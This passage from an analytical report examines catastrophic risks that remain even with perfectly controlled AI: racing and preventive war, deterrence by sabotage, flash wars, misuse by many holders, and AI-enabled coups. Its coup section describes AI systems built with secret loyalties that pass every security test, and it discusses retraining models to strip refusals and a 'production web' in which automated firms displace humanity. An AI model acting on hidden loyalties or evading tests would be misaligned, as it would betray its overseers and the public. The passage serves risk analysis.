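He is even more sceptical of crises that resemble a stag hunt, in which each state would attack only because it expects the other to. He finds it far-fetched that two governments with only this problem could not resolve it by talking. The example of the two states with submarine-tracking AI is such a crisis, so his doubt counts against it. But a government planning to strike would also promise peace, and in a fast crisis there may be little time to find a more convincing signal of peaceful intent.

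### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to the proposal that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The title refers to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AI. Katzke and Futerman grant the advocates of a race two assumptions:

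1. Superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a leap in capability too fast for others to match, and the power to defeat a rival's nuclear retaliation.
2. States are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence would mean. If rivals didn't understand it, they wouldn't be racing and nobody would need to beat them.

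They argue that these same assumptions make the race ruinous, because they imply three dangers.

| Danger | How it follows from the assumptions | Under perfect control |
|---|---|---|
| War between great powers | A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack first | Remains |
| Loss of control | Only very rapid progress gives a decisive advantage, and rapid progress leaves little time to develop safeguards | Disappears |
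| Concentration of power | Whoever commands an AI that can defeat foreign armies can also defeat opponents at home | Remains, and may grow |

Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence that would refuse some of its operators' orders, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. A perfectly controlled superintelligence would lack that safeguard, so the third danger may grow.

The argument about war covers three ways a racing state might avoid an attack. Its rivals might not realise what is at stake, which contradicts the second assumption. The state might hide its progress, but a project of this size would show in its energy use, construction and supply chains. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, which requires a race so close that nobody has a safe lead. If rivals can steal the work by spying, the state loses its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to use force.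 This reasoning applies whether or not the AI obeys.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will. They infer that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

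That conclusion is weaker under perfect control. Racing alone is worth only 2 in their example because it risks all three dangers, and perfect control removes one of them. Leaders might not count another, the concentration of power, as a loss if they would hold that power themselves. Fear of war would then have to be the main reason not to race. With the payoffs of Matrix 5, and a ruinous war in place of the AI disaster, a state would refrain from racing alone only if it saw more than a 5.5% chance of provoking that war. Unlike the chance of an accident, which depends on the technology, the chance of provoking a war depends on what the rival decides to do.

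In the paper's example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China builds it instead. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds superintelligence. With perfect control, the 10% risk falls to zero, and any chance of a Chinese project is reason enough for the United States to build, unless doing so might start a war.

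### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states could prevent a race for dominance by threatening to attack each other's AI projects. Under this form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no state tries to gain sole dominance through AI because it expects rivals to sabotage the project, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. MAIM is modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which no state strikes first because the victim would strike back. The paper claims that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

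The threat is credible only if a state would rather carry it out than live with its rival's AI. A preventive attack requires the same preference, so MAIM relies on the motive that makes war likely to deter states. It could work even in a world with perfect control, because it doesn't require anyone to fear disobedient AI.

One difficulty is that a state must notice a rival's dangerous project in time, without attacking harmless ones. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because today's methods need enormous data centres that satellites can observe. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a project harder to spot. Satellites also can't show what a model can do or what its owner plans to do with it.

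Deterrence also needs a line that both sides recognise. Nuclear deterrence has a clear one, since a state knows when missiles have hit it. AI capabilities grow by degrees, and the same data centre can serve hospitals one month and an army the next. If one state sabotages a rival's AI because it thinks the rival has crossed the line, and the rival disagrees, the rival will see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack. A state that is unsure where its rival draws the line may also build right up to it.

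Limited strikes could also escalate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. A rough calculation shows why limited strikes are tempting. Suppose A gets 1 if it does nothing, as in the last row of the table, 5 if a strike succeeds and keeps the balance even, and −50 if the strike escalates into all-out war. A strikes if it believes the chance of escalation is below about 7%, so a government that would never choose a nuclear war might still risk one.

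It might also have to accept that chance repeatedly. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that the standard theory of preventive war doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. Bombing a data centre delays the rival without making its promises any more believable, and the rival can rebuild. If each strike has a 7% chance of escalation, the chance that at least one of five strikes escalates is about 30%.

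An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues, much as Tan does, that deterrence fails if being first matters enough, because each side then rushes to deploy before the other. Even if it controlled its AI perfectly, the leading state would want to finish before its rival could sabotage the project.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the proposal by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, so states are likely to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. They think it is more useful to ask which measures would make those threats more stable. This reply is fair, because a government can't remove its rivals' motives by rejecting the theory. But predicting that states will threaten each other doesn't show that the threats will keep the peace.

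RAND, an American research institute, has published an alternative called AGI Rideout. It advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. Better defences raise *q*, a state's chance of holding its own after the rival deploys, and so weaken its motive to attack. But the plan works against MAIM, because sabotage deters only if AI projects are easy to disrupt, and Rideout would make American ones harder to disrupt.

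### How likely is a preventive attack?

Writers disagree sharply about how likely such a war is, and Hendrycks and colleagues put the risk near the high end. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory of war to AI and concludes that hidden information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that would push leaders towards such an attack.

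The risk of war depends a lot on what leaders believe about AI. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarised the RAND work as finding that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. In the earlier example, A waits if it believes that B's system has a 20% chance of working and attacks if it believes the chance is 90%, whatever the actual chance is. This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because leaders who don't understand AI may make bad decisions about it, but leaders who expect it to transform the balance of power have more reason to attack.

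The RAND summary *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. It urges strategists to take seriously the possibility that incentives for preventive action might create tension both before and after AGI emerges.

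Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 wargame simulating a race to build radically transformative AI. Players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game's designers explained that, without an earlier treaty protecting other states' autonomy, a state outside the leader's alliance could see the deployment of such AI as a threat to its existence. The result shows that people in that position find the argument for attacking persuasive. It doesn't show how likely real governments would be to attack, because players don't suffer the destruction of a real war if they misjudge, and it was a premise of the game that the AI would be transformative.

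In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The bombing shows that a state can strike data centres in wartime. Because the conflict was already under way, it is little evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

### Wars caused by speed and error

A war could also begin without either government choosing it. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells two versions of a story in which a "flash war" kills everyone. In both, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons. In the first version, each country has set its system to destroy the enemy automatically if it detects an attack, and one system malfunctions. In the second, people watch the system's output under public orders to retaliate, and they launch when the system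 malfunctions and misinforms them.

Perfect control includes competence, so it rules out a malfunctioning AI, but a competent AI can still receive bad data. Suppose a faulty satellite raises a false alarm once in 100,000 days and detects 99% of real attacks. In calm times, when the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an AI that reasons correctly will respond to an alarm by reporting a 9% chance that the attack is real. In a crisis, when the daily chance is one in a thousand, it will report 99%. If its orders are to retaliate when the probability of a real attack reaches 95%, a false alarm during a crisis can start a war even though every AI system does exactly what its government wants.

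Such a war requires both a false warning and a government prepared to retaliate before a warhead lands. Critch therefore treats "accident" and "structural risk" as compatible descriptions of the same war, the first addressed by more reliable sensors and the second by less distrust and better ways to de-escalate. Perfect control of AI would help make the sensors more reliable, but it would not reduce distrust or improve de-escalation.

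Solving alignment might make a war started by a false alarm more likely. A government that doubts its AI has a reason to keep people in charge of the decision to launch, while one that trusts its AI completely may hand over the decision to save time. People would not necessarily prevent the war, as Critch's second version shows, but they take longer to act, which leaves time for data from a second satellite to contradict the first. Critch similarly argues that slow wars give others more chances to propose peace, but he adds that a slow war can still kill everyone if both sides reluctantly keep building deadlier autonomous weapons.

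### Would AI give anyone a decisive advantage?

The strongest versions of these arguments assume that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Katzke and Futerman take this assumption from advocates of a race, such as Aschenbrenner, without defending it. The assumption is doubtful for two reasons.

The first is speed. If AI strengthens armies gradually, rivals can copy the advances or interfere before the gap becomes decisive. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on electricity and other general-purpose technologies. These technologies make states powerful as they spread through the economy, so a country can remain competitive without being first. Amodei has said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that a lead would have to become decisive within months,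 though the gap between countries may be larger.

The second is nuclear retaliation. If a state has ten submarines at sea, each able to destroy several cities, and an attacker's AI has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, there is still a 65% chance that at least one survives. At 99%, that chance falls to 10%. These figures assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently, and a single discovery that exposed every submarine at once would be far more dangerous. But Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States would not risk losing even one major city to win a war with China, so an attacker would need to be almost certain of sinking every submarine.

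The defender can respond by building more submarines or by ordering its own obedient AI to launch on the first warning. That order would restore deterrence, but it would also make a flash war more likely.

Even if the premise is doubtful, the danger remains, because a leader who wrongly believed that a rival was about to become invincible would have the same motive to attack as one who was right. A sudden but moderate shift in power can also be enough to meet Fearon's condition, provided that the attacker thinks it can keep the war small.

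*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection that RAND helped commission and to which Fearon contributed, leaves open how AGI would affect nuclear deterrence. It considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into many more hands.

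## When many hold obedient AI, and when one does

If obedient AI gives destructive power to many more actors, one who wants destruction, or who expects to win by attacking first, may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the great powers bargain successfully. Limiting obedient AI to a few holders would reduce that danger, but a single holder might be able to rule everyone else.

### Herd's argument and his revisions

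Seth Herd's forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches disaster in five steps:

1. The people who build the first AGI will make it follow orders.
2. No early holder will use its AI to stop everyone else from building one.
3. The number of holders therefore grows, and their systems become able to improve their own design.
4. Whoever attacks first probably wins.
5. So somebody eventually attacks, and the result is extinction or a permanent dystopia.

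Developers might not build purely obedient AI, since companies already train their models to refuse some orders. But refusals offer little protection once models spread. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour developers trained into a model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can retrain the model to obey. Herd's argument requires only some of the holders to have obedient AI.

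A pivotal act is an action that stops anyone else from building AGI. Herd expected AI to improve fairly gradually, so the first AGI could not do anything as decisive as sending tiny machines to melt its rivals' chips. Its owner would have to hack into rival projects, sabotage them, and then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war. Private owners might not dare to try. A government would be more likely to try, but its attempt would also be more likely to escalate.

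One commenter saw a contradiction here. If whoever attacks first wins, an early holder of AGI should be able to attack, win and prevent further AGI. If an attack can't prevent further AGI, a later attacker couldn't hold on to its victory either. One reply was that a successful attack can still be dangerous and bloody, so decent people may delay until it would be bloodier still or until someone worse attacks. Two days after publishing, Herd added that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act after all, even if it is risky. This changes the danger he predicts, because if those groups succeed, there will be very few holders rather than thousands.

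The claim that more actors will acquire AGI depends on what it costs. Herd notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons, eight decades after the first bomb. Training an advanced model also takes scarce equipment, but a finished model, unlike a warhead, can be copied cheaply.

Herd explains why the first attacker would win by imagining a holder who tells its AI to hide, build self-replicating factories, and use them to become more intelligent and invent weapons until one works. The factories could be underground or far from Earth. But a hidden project starts small. If it begins with a thousandth of a leading state's industrial capacity and doubles every six months, while the state's doubles every year, it needs about ten years to catch up and has to stay hidden throughout. Herd also cites Eli Tyre, who says the argument assumes that the decisive way of fighting favours either attackers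 or the more intelligent side, and that somebody can develop and deploy it cheaply or quietly. Tyre considers these assumptions reasonable because of adverse selection. An attacker can choose among many ways of fighting and needs only one that meets the conditions.

Even a successful attack might not be a disaster, since the winner could use little violence and govern well. Herd answers that the ruthless have an advantage, because they order their AI to attack while better people are still hoping for peace. That is a good reason to expect a bad winner when there are thousands of holders, but a weaker one if the first few groups act early, because the outcome then depends on their character.

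More holders also make restraint harder for those who want peace. In the stag hunt of Matrix 2, a state did best to restrain itself if it was more than 50% sure that its rival would. Suppose a holder with the same payoffs faces many rivals, and an attack by any one of them spoils the benefit of restraint. If it is 99% sure that each rival will restrain itself, independently of the others, it is 92% sure that eight rivals all will, but only 37% sure that 99 all will. With 69 or more rivals, its confidence falls below 50% and attacking becomes its best response.

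After the discussion, Herd concluded that humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless those systems find ways to coordinate that nobody has thought of yet.

### When a principal wants destruction

Herd's attacker wants to win, but some people might want only to destroy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Suppose a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal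 from circulation. People would have destroyed many cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination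 problems, and people have very different motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Perfect control of AI changes none of these features. If an AI's principal belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the AI competently helps carry out the destruction. Bostrom cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda, both of which tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Obedient AI could give such groups expertise they would otherwise have to recruit, and it would not back out as a human recruit might.

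The danger depends on how destructive a single weapon would be as well as on how easy it is to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could in a year make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

For the same reason, reducing the number of people who want destruction may help less than expected. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. He assumes that the number of attackers needed is about equally likely to fall in any of several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed is more than half the original number of attackers but no more than the original number. That range covers about 0.3 of an order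 of magnitude, which is 5% of the possibilities if they span six orders of magnitude, or 10% if they span three.

The submarine-tracking AI from the start of this report is a different kind of vulnerability in Bostrom's scheme, because it gives ordinary governments a strong incentive to attack. Making just a few governments more peaceful could help a great deal in that case.

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

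### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each holder of obedient AI has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, whatever the others do. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one causes one in a given year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Holders | Chance within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 9 | 0.9% | 9% | 36% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
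| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With nine holders, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 77 years. This fits Herd's view that a handful of holders might survive for a time but not indefinitely.

The figure of 0.1% is invented, and history provides only a weak test of it. The nine nuclear states have had the bomb for a combined total of very roughly 500 years, and none has started a nuclear war since 1945. The chance of such a record would be about 60% if the risk were 0.1% per state per year, and still about 5% if it were 0.6%. So the record is consistent with a risk of almost zero or one several times higher than the table assumes. It also excludes 1945, when the only state that had the bomb used it on two cities.

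The calculation assumes that holders' risks are independent. But the same facts about human nature or technology could make all of them safe or all of them dangerous. Suppose it is equally likely that every holder has a yearly risk of 0.2% and that none has any risk. The average is still 0.1%, but the combined yearly risk falls from 63% to 43% with a thousand holders and barely changes with nine.

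Fear has the opposite effect. If holders attack because they expect others to attack, each new holder makes the existing ones more dangerous. Suppose a holder's yearly risk is 0.0125% for each rival it faces. With nine holders, that is 0.1% each, as before. With 20, it is about 0.24% each, and the total risk is 4.6%, instead of the 2% it would be if each holder's risk stayed at 0.1%. A commenter on Herd's post suggested that more holders might instead mean more deterrence, because an aggressor would have to expect retaliation from all the others. That could restrain a government that wants to survive, but not the apocalyptic residual, because deterrence fails against people who accept their own destruction.

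The calculation also assumes that all holders have equally dangerous systems. If nine governments had the best AI and the other 991 holders had weaker systems with a yearly risk of 0.001% each, the total risk would be about 1.9%, not 63%. The risk stays this low only while the weaker systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Once they can cause one, a government's better model helps only if it can stop the attack.

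Finally, the calculation leaves out defence. If defenders stopped 99% of attempts, the risk with a thousand equal holders would fall to about 1% a year, the same as with ten holders and no defence.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), writers also use the term for how tempting an attack is, how much damage it does, or how vulnerable states are to coercion. According to the paper, asking which side AI favours may not be very useful, because the aim is to shift the balance towards defence in either case. But the answer matters a great deal for Herd's argument.

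Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examined how an attacker's chance of success changes as both sides invest more. They used contest success functions, which give that chance based on how much each side invests. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws, more investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

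In a simplified example of how this can happen, a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender are equally likely to find any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so an attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
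| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

At first, better tools mainly give the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later, the defender finds nearly every flaw the attacker does. AI that searches for flaws could therefore make the world more dangerous for some years and safer afterwards.

The number of attackers also matters. Suppose attackers search independently and the defender fails if any of them succeeds. If the defender and every attacker each have a 1% chance of finding each flaw, going from one attacker to 100 raises the chance of a successful attack from 9.5% to over 99.9%. If they each have a 99% chance of finding each flaw, the chance of a successful attack stays below 10%. In this example, extra attackers add much more risk when defences are weak.

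Defenders also have to use the tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations that lag behind in cybersecurity, notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only if companies invest in defence. In its example, if one attacker's chance of finding each flaw rises to 50% while a hospital's stays at 1%, the attack succeeds 99.9% of the time. Perfect control would not solve this, because an obedient AI doesn't repair its owner's software unless asked.

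Biology looks worse for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that a defender with a very capable model for predicting proteins still might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The defender's lead also shrinks if performance in a field approaches a ceiling, because the best model is then little better than those many people have. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours, but governments need much longer to make a vaccine and give it to billions of people.

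Even a shift towards offence isn't always bad for states. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worse when offence has a large advantage, because war is likely, though wars tend to be smaller, shorter and less damaging. They do worst in between, where deterring an attack takes heavy spending on arms. This result depends on wars becoming less damaging as attack becomes easier. A pathogen that spreads around the world would not make war less damaging, so the model gives little reassurance about the attackers who worried Bostrom.

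The evidence therefore supports Herd's claim about the first attacker more strongly for biological attacks than for attacks in general. It is also easier to defend the claim that somebody could cause mass death than the claim that somebody could attack and win, because a pandemic doesn't give the attacker control over the survivors.

### Alignment techniques that make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim that many alignment techniques make catastrophic misuse more likely, because an AI is a poor weapon if its user can't steer it. A plan to overthrow a government, for example, has many steps, and nobody can rely on an AI to carry them out if it may start pursuing something else halfway.

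In one group of techniques, called learning from feedback, people or another AI rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they prefer. Developers use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a person planning an attack. Harmlessness counteracts this, but the same training can also remove it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a version in which an AI gives the ratings, acknowledges that this version makes it easier to train harmful systems too.

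Another technique, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly. Researchers identify patterns that correspond to traits such as honesty or power-seeking, then strengthen or weaken them. This can make a model more honest or more deceptive. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, also lets people redirect it towards a harmful goal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by users, who can jailbreak a model, and by designers, who can retrain it or change its internal activity. Perfect control rules out jailbreaking, but it doesn't restrain a designer whose orders the AI follows, or a government that can give the designer orders. Releasing a model's weights gives everyone who downloads them the same power as a designer.

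They also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match its principal's goals now, from dynamic alignment, in which the AI's goals change as the principal's do. Long plans require dynamic alignment because the principal's goals will change before the plans are complete. They consider dynamic alignment more open to misuse, and perfect control is a form of it.

The trade-off isn't a logical necessity, and they describe several kinds of research that need not increase misuse:

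- Robustness research makes an AI's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs, without giving it new goals. If the original goals were bad, however, a very robust AI would be hard to correct.
- An inclusive alignment target would have the AI serve everyone whose interests matter morally, so that no group is left outside for the others to harm.
- Closed-ended goals limit what an AI tries to do. "Have fun tonight" gives it less reason to gather power than "maximise pleasure".
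- An AI that follows learned habits instead of making long plans might be less likely to seek power even if its goals were wrong.

Aligning an AI to an inclusive target amounts to aligning it to humanity, and developers may not want to build such an AI. Giving AI closed-ended goals mostly protects against disobedient AI. A ruler could still use an obedient AI to seize power through a series of closed-ended orders.

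Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung place more hope in social measures, because these often reduce both misuse and misalignment. Their examples include less racing between developers, outside risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and rules requiring companies to identify their customers. They admit that their assessment is speculative and covers only a few techniques. Still, the argument about designers is hard to rebut if control is perfect, because the AI then follows its designer's orders.

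### When one person commands the machines

The most direct way to keep obedient AI away from would-be destroyers is to let very few people hold it. Bostrom acknowledges that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could in theory be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose safety on the rest of the world in an emergency. But whoever commands that superpower's AI might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

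Rulers have always depended on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decrees, and workers to produce what the state taxes, and all of these people can refuse. Suppose a president can cancel an election only if 50 generals and officials go along with it, and each has a 95% chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is about 8%. If obedient machines replace 45 of them, it rises to 77%, and if machines replace all 50, nobody is left to refuse. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so one refusal may encourage other officials to refuse, but it wouldn't sway obedient machines.

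Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways it raises this risk. Heads of government or military commanders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until they could take over.

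If the robots have a secret loyalty, the army that deploys them only appears to control them. The person who built in the loyalty has perfect control.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a holder could take power without an open coup, by using AI to manipulate people into accepting the holder as their leader. They doubt that anyone could safely have so much power. Such a regime might also be permanent, which would be a catastrophe even if nobody died. Bostrom warns that better surveillance would protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

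Nobody has tried to replace an army or a civil service with machines, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would work. A ruler whose AI runs in data centres would still need people to maintain power stations and guard buildings until robots could do that work. The danger is therefore greatest once AI can do physical as well as mental work, though AI that only plans and persuades could help someone win over the soldiers they need before then.

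Competition between states can make a seizure of power easier. A government that fears a rival's AI has reason to gather its best researchers and chips in one secret project, remove oversight that slows the project, and replace soldiers with faster machines. These steps may strengthen the state against foreign enemies, but they also leave fewer people able to resist whoever controls the project.

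Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups rather than a few insiders. They want governments to set principles for official use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

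Rules that make an AI refuse to help with a coup are compatible with perfect control if the AI's principal is the state as an institution and the person giving the order is only one of the state's officials. An AI that obeys the constitution can refuse the president and still do what its principal wants. In practice, though, whoever can change the AI's rules is its real principal. If the president can change them alone, they don't protect against a coup by the president. This safeguard therefore works only if changing the rules requires the consent of people who don't answer to the president.

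Buying from several suppliers makes the state safer if a plotter needs most of its machines, but less safe if one supplier's machines are enough. If each of four independent suppliers has a 5% chance of having built in a secret loyalty, the chance that all four have done so is less than one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one has is about 19%.

### How many holders would be safest?

If more people hold obedient AI, more of them could use it to cause destruction, but if only a few hold it, there are fewer who could stop one of them from taking over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find this tension in the debate over releasing models' weights. Releasing them lets more people misuse a model, but keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power, and they consider concentrated power crucial to catastrophic misuse.

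Suppose each holder adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of destructive use, and the yearly chance that somebody permanently seizes power is 2% divided by the number of holders, because rivals can resist. The total risk is then 2.1% a year with either one holder or 20, though nearly all of it comes from a seizure of power in the first case and from destructive use in the second. The total is lowest with four or five holders, at 0.9%.

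These numbers are hypothetical, and the best number of holders depends on them. One holder would be safest if a single holder had only a 0.1% yearly chance of seizing power, but if that chance were 10%, ten holders would be safest. The calculation also treats a small group of holders as rivals. If they colluded, they would be no safer than one holder. Even a 0.9% yearly risk adds up to about 60% over a century, so limiting the number of holders would mainly delay a catastrophe.

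Herd would use that time to end the competition. He hopes the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will recognise the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI, and share the benefits widely so that other governments accept it. They would enforce the moratorium with their AI, using as little force as possible. Then they would have their obedient AI work out how to align an AI to human values, and launch an aligned AI that nobody controls before a ruthless person gets hold of the obedient one. The holders would have to give up their power at the end, and this step most needs an explanation because Herd expects them to like power. If several holders could agree to enforce a ban together, they might check one another.

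Another possibility is to let many people have AI and watch what they do with it. Bostrom describes an extreme version, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. If the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of global output. Bostrom doesn't endorse the system, but he points out that it would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he concedes that this would make oppression more likely. Obedient AI would make such a system cheaper to run and easier to abuse, since it could be used against political opponents as readily as against terrorists. Herd mentions Steve Omohundro's suggestion that encryption might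 allow monitoring without a general loss of privacy, but doesn't know whether this is possible.

A milder arrangement would let people use AI without controlling it. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers never own the machines. AI companies could likewise serve millions of customers without releasing their models' weights, and refuse requests for help with weapons. Customers would get most of the benefits, and destructive people would have to deceive a supplier. This leaves great power with the suppliers, so it also needs the safeguards against coups.

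Defenders could also get new capabilities first. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, a company might let the makers of widely used software search for flaws with a new model before it releases the model to the public. This helps if they fix the flaws before the release. It helps much less where no good defence exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that developing AI for defence can speed up offence.

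While the AI remains perfectly obedient, supplying it as a service with strong checks on the suppliers seems the most promising of these arrangements. Fewer people could then order an attack, but others would still share the benefits. This arrangement becomes hard to maintain if anyone can build a comparable system cheaply. If the AI were instead aligned to humanity, the number of holders would matter less, because the AI would refuse to help with either a massacre or a coup. But it would keep refusing only while nobody could retrain it, and the people best placed to retrain it already control the most powerful systems.

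## Losing human influence without any disobedience

Unlike an attack or a coup, the fourth route to catastrophe, the gradual loss of human influence, doesn't need anybody to order it. It can happen through many small steps, each taken for a sensible reason. Critch's "production web" story is an early version of this scenario. He and Paul Christiano argued mainly about whether it could happen if AI did what its owners wanted.

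### The production web

The first version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* runs as follows:

1. Competing technology companies sell an AI assistant that studies a firm's cash flow, communications and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them.
2. Firms in nearly every industry replace managers with it, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that don't do so fall behind.
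3. The most automated firms negotiate and deliver fastest, so they trade more and more with each other. Between them, the firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can soon operate without anything from outside.
4. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these firms. The workers leave with generous payments.
5. Banks run by people are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they relied on. Courts that look for harm to consumers find only cheap and plentiful goods.
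6. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories too much to stop them, and the factories are well defended.
7. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

In Critch's second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. In the fastest version, automated organisations win people over with free houses and start covering the Earth with factories early in their second year.

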